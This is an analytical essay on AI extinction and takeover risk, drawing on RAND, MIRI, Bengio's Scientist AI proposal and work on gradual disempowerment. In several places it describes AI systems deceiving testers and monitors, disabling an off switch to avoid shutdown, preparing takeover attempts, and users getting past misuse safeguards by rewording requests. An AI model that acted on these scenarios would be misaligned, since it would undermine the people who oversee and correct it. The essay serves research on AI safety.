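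Some people hope that an AI would keep trading with us even after it could do everything better, because under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at every task. MIRI replies that the principle holds only if neither party can gain more by force. Suppose a person produces 1 unit of work a day, and the land and energy that keep her alive could run computers that produce 50. An AI would gain from trading for her 1 unit if it couldn't take the land and energy, but if it could, it would gain 50 by taking them. MIRI gives the example of horses, which people stopped keeping for work once they had cars.

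Bengio and colleagues think a deal with an AI is possible while neither side could be sure of winning a conflict, which is also why two countries with nuclear weapons may keep the peace. They doubt the deal would last once one side became much more capable, and compare a superintelligence to an invasive species that competes with us for the same niche.

### RAND's extinction scenarios

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its first author, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could succeed in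 killing every person, not whether it would try. A disaster that left a few thousand people alive didn't count, because they could eventually repopulate the Earth.

They examined three existing threats:

| Threat | What RAND found | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and spread out, even for all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads |
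| Pathogens | Possible, but they couldn't determine how likely | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Climate | Ordinary climate change wouldn't do it, but gases with a much stronger warming effect could | Someone would have to make the gases on a huge scale without getting caught |

Extinction requires far more than an ordinary catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis, because the researchers found that it was a true extinction threat. However, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that they couldn't tell how AI would be instrumental in causing it. They also considered combinations of methods. Survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, so two methods that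 each left people alive might together kill everyone.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't discover the plan
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any of them would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

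RAND's first condition, that extinction has to be intentional, seems to contradict MIRI, which thinks an AI could wipe people out without aiming to. MIRI imagines machines that build more machines so quickly that their waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within months. RAND didn't examine this possibility, so its condition applies only to the three scenarios it studied. But MIRI's scenario requires an industry that can build and repair itself without people, which is far beyond anything that exists. The two accounts also disagree less than they seem to, because an AI could pursue extinction as an instrumental goal, as Bostrom's pi-calculating agent might, and it would then meet RAND's first condition.

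The Existential Risk Observatory made a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940, the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as necessary to cause extinction.

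This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from RAND's study that AI poses no existential risk, because a permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody lived. It is a weaker reply to the study itself, which was about extinction, as a reader pointed out in the comments. Also, the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their towns, whereas an AI without robots would need many people to enforce its orders, and those people could change sides.

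### How many things have to go wrong

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) finds that writers mostly describe extinction risks in vague terms, without concrete steps from present systems to catastrophe. MIRI and Bengio et al. answer that nobody can predict the steps, just as we can't predict Stockfish's moves even though we know it will beat us.

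We know Stockfish will beat a human because it has done so many times under fixed rules, and because both sides start with the same pieces. If it started with only its king, it would lose to any competent player. A new AI owns no power stations, factories or armies, so we can't infer from the chess analogy whether better strategy would make up for its worse starting position.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, try to say what would have to go wrong without describing how anyone could do it. They list six barriers that might all have to fail before a misaligned system caused an existential catastrophe:

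1. Developers fail to align the system.
2. Tests don't reveal the problem.
3. Restrictions on the system don't contain it.
4. Companies and governments let it operate anyway.
5. People don't manage to interrupt it.
6. Too little survives for people to recover.

The order can vary, and some routes bypass some barriers. For example, a person who misuses an obedient system doesn't need alignment to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each stage needs its own evidence, because showing that an AI could cause a severe disaster doesn't show that nobody would survive it. They express this as:

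P(existential catastrophe through disaster) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q)

Here Q is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent loss, including extinction, if the disaster happens. If the disaster has a probability of 10 per cent, the probability that it happens and causes a permanent loss is 0.5 per cent when Q is 95 per cent, and 8 per cent when Q is 20 per cent. They give no estimates of their own, and they count permanent disempowerment without a disaster separately.

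Much of the disagreement between RAND and MIRI is about Q. After an AI takeover, the AI may still be there and have a reason to remove the survivors, which would make Q much lower than after a nuclear war or a natural pandemic, when nothing hunts for them. RAND allowed for this by asking whether an AI could keep operating without people, and found that with present technology it couldn't.

The six barriers may also not be independent. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, all six would fail 1.6 per cent of the time. But an AI that can deceive its testers can probably also deceive the people who monitor it, so one failure makes others more likely. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work. If it made ten independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 65 per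 cent of the time. The 65 per cent figure is too high if the first failed attempt would alert people to the rest.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument focuses on the wrong property. They think it should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. By that standard, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

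Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the fear of losing control as an argument with two steps, in which greater capability gives AI more power and more power leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence usually assume that the first step will happen, so they try to give a powerful AI good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by not letting capable systems acquire much power.

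Like Gwern, they expect AI that needs human approval for every action to lose out to faster competitors, so they prefer methods from other kinds of engineering. A company can give each system access only to what its task requires, make actions reversible, monitor for unusual behaviour, and install automatic cut-outs like the circuit breakers in a house. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying and overseeing what AI does. They also expect market forces to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo was careful and did better than Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records.

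Salim (2024) similarly argues in *What is AI superintelligence?* that a highly automated system can still give people a high level of control. A passenger in a self-driving taxi touches neither the wheel nor the brakes, but chooses the destination and can ask the car to stop. The car has no plan that stopping would disrupt, so it has no reason to resist. People lose control of an autonomous system when it has a reason to resist correction and is able to. Salim is therefore right that people needn't lose control of an autonomous superintelligence, but whether they would depends on its goals.

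The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The paper compares their doubts about "superintelligence" to doubts about whether a machine could be bigger than a person. We might argue about whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet obviously is. Similarly, intelligence may be hard to define precisely, but a large enough difference in intelligence would still matter.

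The AI Futures Project's more important objection is about who decides how much power AI gets. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to hospitals and courts, where safety concerns have kept the use of AI decades behind the technology. The Project answers that the least cautious users set the pace. It expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers in 2025. It also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without going through their institutions. It accepts that industry will adopt AI more slowly, especially where it must build robots and refit factories, but doesn't think these obstacles are insurmountable.

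The Hugging Face break-in gives each side some support. A plan to limit AI's power has to work against systems that look for ways around the limits, as those agents did. But the agents succeeded largely because of ordinary security failures, which better security practice can reduce.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also say that people can use AI to defend themselves. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who have AI help. This is plausible if the helper is trustworthy and as capable as the AI it is watching. If both are copies of one misaligned model, the defenders may be relying on the system they are defending against. Bengio and colleagues add that even good AI helpers might not be enough, because some attacks are much faster than the defence against them. A friendly superintelligence might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still need months or years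 to test it and produce enough.

### Estimates of the risk

Nobody has a record of similar events from which to calculate the probability of extinction, so the published figures are personal judgments:

| Whose judgment | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, August 2023 | 10 to 90% | An extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
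| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, on what he would tell governments | 10% | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years |
| Hinton, April 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat" |
| MIRI's research leadership | At least 90% | Extinction, if governments don't respond aggressively and soon |
| Forecasters, according to Vermeer | Often 0 to 10% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |

Bengio and colleagues also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers gave a probability above 10 per cent that superintelligence would have catastrophic results, including extinction.

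These numbers are hard to compare because they refer to different events, periods and conditions. MIRI's figure applies only if governments don't step in. Someone who agreed with it but thought there was a 50 per cent chance of an effective ban would put the overall risk at about 45 per cent. Estimates also depend on the assumed speed of progress. One commenter on MIRI's essay thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with roughly human-level AI before it became obviously superintelligent.

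Vermeer and his colleagues doubted that such forecasts were much use to policymakers, and Bengio and colleagues also think the probability is very hard to determine. They disagree about how to respond. Bengio and colleagues think nobody should build superintelligent agents until there is a way to make them safe. Vermeer thinks people value AI's benefits too much to give them up because of a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would instead reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research, which would make extinction less likely whether or not an AI ever tried to cause it.

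## 2025 to 2026: superintelligence without goals and catastrophe without an autonomous AI

Bengio and colleagues want developers to build Scientist AI instead of superintelligent agents. It would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. A version far more capable than people would be a superintelligence without goals, and the takeover argument wouldn't apply to it. Other dangers might remain, because people could use the system to kill, and a society could lose control of its future to AI systems that weren't trying to take control.

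### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 proposal has two main parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Bengio and colleagues separate the two because describing how something works is often much easier than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing Go well takes a large neural network.

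The world model keeps every plausible theory instead of choosing one. It weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short its description is. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Suppose two theories fit the trial results of a new drug equally well, but one takes two more bits to describe. The shorter theory gets a weight of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. If the shorter theory implies a 1 per cent chance of liver damage and the longer one implies 50 per cent, the inference machine should answer:

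0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%

A system that relied only on the best theory would answer 1 per cent, and doctors might prescribe a dangerous drug.

Most training text records what people have said, so a system that learns to imitate it may reproduce their mistakes as well as their goals. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, plans to avoid this by rewriting the data first. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes recording measurements, proofs and the output of computer code as facts, and almost everything else as statements made by particular people. The system then estimates separately whether each statement is true. A villain's threat in a novel would be evidence about what the novelist wrote, and the system would have no reason to imitate it.

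Scientist AI's training objective depends only on a fixed set of data. Its answers can't change that data, so influencing the world would not improve its score. LawZero illustrates the danger of doing otherwise with a footballer who wants to predict Brazil's results at the World Cup. If he plays for Brazil, he can forecast a defeat and then lose on purpose. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts might similarly learn to make the world more predictable. Developers also mustn't choose between versions according to what happened when people used them, for example by keeping the one customers liked best, because that would bring back the incentive to influence the world.

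Users could also ask about an imagined world in which the system's answer has no effect. Suppose a shaky bank will survive unless its customers panic. A published forecast of a 5 per cent chance of collapse might keep them calm, while a forecast of 90 per cent might start a run. Each forecast would make itself roughly correct, so a system with a hidden preference could choose between them without losing accuracy. If users instead ask how likely the bank is to collapse when nobody sees the forecast, the system has no such choice. However, its answer may no longer be right once somebody publishes it.

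*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the design that handles self-fulfilling answers differently. The system can predict the effects of releasing each possible answer, but if more than one would be self-fulfilling, ordinary software that people can inspect chooses between them.

The system would keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden agent might still work out its situation from the wording of a question. They suggest leaving the AI itself out of questions where possible. They would also reject contradictory questions, because any probability would be an equally valid answer and a hidden agent would have another free choice.

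### Proposed uses and progress so far

Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to help with research by suggesting experiments that distinguish between competing theories. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If an experiment has a 90 per cent chance of success under both, its result won't help us decide between them. If the chance is 90 per cent under the first theory and 10 per cent under the second, a success will shift the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favour of the first. The system would only need to calculate which experiment is most informative, and people could carry it out.

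The system can also serve as a guardrail that blocks harmful answers or actions. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the surrounding software withholds it. The decision depends on how much risk the answer adds. If the chance of harm would have been 1 per cent without an answer, releasing the estimate would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

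The same check could apply to actions that another company's agent proposes. But Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so LawZero would have to keep up with the leading companies.

They also hope that Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether a superintelligent agent can ever be safe. They think people might need a safe one to defend themselves against a dangerous one. An agent helping with this research could sabotage it by proposing designs with hidden flaws, whereas a system without goals would have no reason to.

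LawZero had not demonstrated a working Scientist AI by late 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to show its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) says it will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. Its published work is mainly theory, including a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *The Scientist AI*. LawZero has also run an experiment in which existing language models often detected when researchers had disturbed their internal activity.

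In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the methods Scientist AI would use to generate theories only in specialised fields, on theories short enough for a fairly small neural network to write. It is therefore unknown whether Scientist AI could match today's leading models, let alone far surpass people.

### Whether goals could appear in training

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to think that a sufficiently capable predictor is unlikely to develop goals its training didn't reward. A theory that includes a hidden agenda has a longer description, and 10 extra bits would cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. Plotting would also use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions. They added that the threat needs more research.

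The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues tries to limit the probability mathematically. It covers predictors that would cause a specified harm even with a guardrail, because they underestimate the danger of their own answers. The proof groups all possible predictors by how well they score in training, and shows that:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

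Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and to seriously harm 100 users it would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, however, and the errors might share a cause. A single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could produce all 10,000, and R might then be closer to 1 per cent.

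They expect C to be small because the training never rewards an answer for its effects. But nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but a failed search wouldn't prove it. The theorem is useful because it identifies what has to be true for training to be safe, but the evidence that those conditions hold is still informal.

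Bengio told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The published argument covers only dangers that arise inside the predictor, so it leaves out misuse, honest mistakes and agents that people build from the predictor.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

A user, or a short program, could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. Its answers might remain honest, but an honest answer about which plan would produce the most paperclips may include disabling the factory's off switch. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous instrumental goals could return when people ask for plans. They propose using another copy of the system to check for harm, restricting access, and relying on laws and treaties for what technical measures can't prevent.

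Checking each step separately may not be enough. If each of 500 answers increased the odds of a disaster by 1 per cent, together they would multiply the odds by about 145. The 2026 paper suggests a risk budget for the whole series, but leaves the details to future work.

People may also want agents because they are more useful than tools, as Gwern argued. Bengio and colleagues originally answered that much scientific work doesn't require an agent, and that a trustworthy predictor could make other people's agents safer. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that Bengio has since extended the design and believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If Bengio is right, people would largely no longer have to choose between usefulness and safety. However, the combined system would have goals and could pursue them, so its safety would depend on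 the predictor correctly judging every important action.

Wiblin also reports the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late, because leading systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero's initial $40 million was less than a thousandth of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google planned to spend on AI data centres in 2025.

A superintelligence could plausibly lack a goal, since no step in the design obviously requires one. It is much less plausible that everyone with access to the system would leave it without one.

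### Agents that plan only a short way ahead

Developers who do build agents could limit how far ahead the agents plan, making them what researchers call myopic. Bengio and colleagues mention this as one way to stop an agent from forming complex and dangerous plans, along with narrowing its knowledge or range of actions.

The off-switch calculation shows how this could help. Suppose the agent counts only the 10 units of its goal that it can achieve in the next hour, rather than all 100. Even if the whole 30 per cent risk of shutdown falls within that hour, disabling the switch saves only 3 units on average and still loses 5, so the agent does better to leave the switch alone.

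This is only a partial measure, because the agent would still disable the switch if doing so were easy enough. It could also do a lot of harm in an hour, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers. And a user could link many short plans by having the agent save notes for its next run, which would restore some of the long-term planning the limit was meant to prevent.

### Deliberate misuse of expert advice

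Misuse doesn't require an AI to have a goal, because a person already has one. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, the system may work exactly as its developers intended. To cause extinction with a pathogen, all of the following would have to happen:

1. Someone wants to kill everyone, or is willing to risk it.
2. They get advice from an AI that human experts would refuse to give.
3. They obtain the materials and manage to make the pathogen.
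4. It spreads faster than people can detect and contain it.
5. It reaches every group of people and leaves no survivors who could rebuild the population.

AI most directly affects the second and third steps. Grey and Segerie warn that a single motivated person with AI might accomplish what once required a team of experts and large resources. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. Better advice might have corrected some of its mistakes, though the cult would still have needed equipment and practical skill to follow it.

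Safeguards have to work nearly every time. Suppose ten people try to get such advice, and each words the request in 50 ways. If the safeguards independently stop 99 per cent of attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If they stop 99.99 per cent, the chance that any will succeed is about 5 per cent. Someone might also divide the project into questions that each look harmless, which again raises the problem of accumulating risk.

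The first four steps could lead to a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people. The fifth is much harder, because a pathogen can't search for the isolated communities in RAND's study, and the person who released it might be dead. If an autonomous system searched for them, the catastrophe would no longer result from misused advice alone. Extinction by this route is possible, but its probability is unknown, and a disaster with survivors seems more likely.

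Misuse could also lead to an existential catastrophe in which most people survive. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could use Scientist AI to design propaganda, model voters and plan how to suppress opposition. A ruler who did this well enough might never lose power. The regime would need people or machines to carry out its orders, so obedient police robots could make it more durable than past dictatorships. The robots would need a great deal of autonomy but no aims beyond their orders.

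### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Gradual disempowerment is a passive loss of control that people eventually can't reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain in which AI takes over important decisions, people lose meaningful influence, and realistic ways of regaining it disappear. Grey and Segerie call this kind of risk systemic because it doesn't require any one AI system to behave badly.

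Competition could start the process. Suppose companies run by AI and companies run by people begin with equal shares of an economy, and the AI-run companies grow by 5 per cent a year while the others grow by 2 per cent. After 25 years, the companies run by people would have about a third of the economy, and after 100 years about 5 per cent, even if no company intended this.

People's political influence might shrink along with their economic role. A government that no longer needs citizens' work or taxes has less reason to listen to them, and an automated army can't refuse its orders. Citizens might keep the right to vote but depend on AI to tell them what the government is doing and what the alternatives are.

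The hardest claim to support is that the loss would be permanent. No AI in this scenario needs to resist correction, so people could reverse course if enough of them agreed. But if only one country returned to human managers, it might fall behind its rivals, and the owners of AI-run companies would have reason to oppose the change. A slow process gives people more time to respond, but they may lose the skills to run things themselves in the meantime. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation isn't disempowerment if people keep effective rights to decide, can replace the systems, and have institutions that can change the arrangement.

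Extinction is a less direct danger than permanent disempowerment because it would require at least two further steps. The economy would have to run without human labour, and people would have to lose access to what keeps them alive. For example, AI-run companies might outbid people for farmland because data centres and solar panels earned more than crops. People could then starve even though no system aimed to kill them. Governments would have to let this happen, or be powerless to stop it.

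This scenario still involves goals. AI-run companies pursue profit, and their systems pursue the tasks they receive. Together they might push the economy towards an outcome nobody chose. But the argument doesn't require a single superintelligence with a plan, or a system that rejects the goals its owner gave it. Aligning each AI to obey its owner would not prevent that outcome, and might speed it up by making people more willing to delegate to AI.

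### Accidents in linked automated systems

Failures could happen faster where automated systems depend on one another. Grey and Segerie name cascading failures across connected infrastructure as a risk, and Sienicki and Sienicki add that many institutions could fail together if they rely on the same models. Suppose ten electricity companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious software failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail that year is one in 10^20. If all ten use the same model, and one flaw would disable it everywhere, the chance is 1 per cent.

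In such an accident, control systems across a continent might misread an unusual surge in demand and shut down power lines. Phones, payments and water pumps would then fail. Other automated systems would make bad decisions because they had lost their data, and repair crews would struggle to coordinate. Each system would perform a limited task but would act autonomously, because nobody could approve its decisions quickly enough.

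Ordinary software has already caused a milder version. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. Most were working again within about two weeks.

People would probably recover from much worse accidents too. A blackout lasting months could kill millions, but the fault wouldn't resist repair, just as the nuclear contamination Carlsmith describes wouldn't resist cleanup. An accident that started a nuclear war could kill far more, though RAND's findings suggest that it wouldn't kill everyone. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, which would also be an existential catastrophe, but this is extremely unlikely according to work that Grey and Segerie cite.

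An accident could still contribute to extinction in combination with another threat. A long blackout might disable the laboratories that would otherwise detect a pathogen, or weaken the people trying to contain a hostile AI. The outcome would then also depend on what that other threat requires.

### What each scenario requires

The table compares these scenarios with takeover by a misaligned agent. "Goals in the AI" includes goals that people assign, and "physical action" includes action by people who follow an AI's advice.

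| Scenario | Superhuman capability? | Goals in the AI? | Autonomy? | Physical action? | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned agent | Yes, at least in skills that bring power | Yes, lasting ones that conflict with human interests | Yes | Yes, eventually without human labour | Extinction |
| A predictor that a program turns into an agent | Yes, for a takeover | The combined system has one, which the user supplies | Yes | Yes | Extinction, if the combined system escapes control |
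| Misuse of advice to make a pathogen | Not necessarily; expert-level advice may be enough | No | No | Yes, by people | Mass death; extinction is possible but harder |
| A ruler's use of obedient AI to keep power | Not necessarily | Only assigned ones | Not for advice; yes for robots that replace police or soldiers | Yes, by people or machines | A permanent dictatorship |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not at first; AI must be cheaper or better at most important work | Only assigned ones | Yes, increasingly | Yes, if machines replace most human labour | Permanent disempowerment; extinction only after further steps |
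| An accident in linked systems | No | Only limited tasks | Yes | Yes, through infrastructure | Mass death, probably with recovery |
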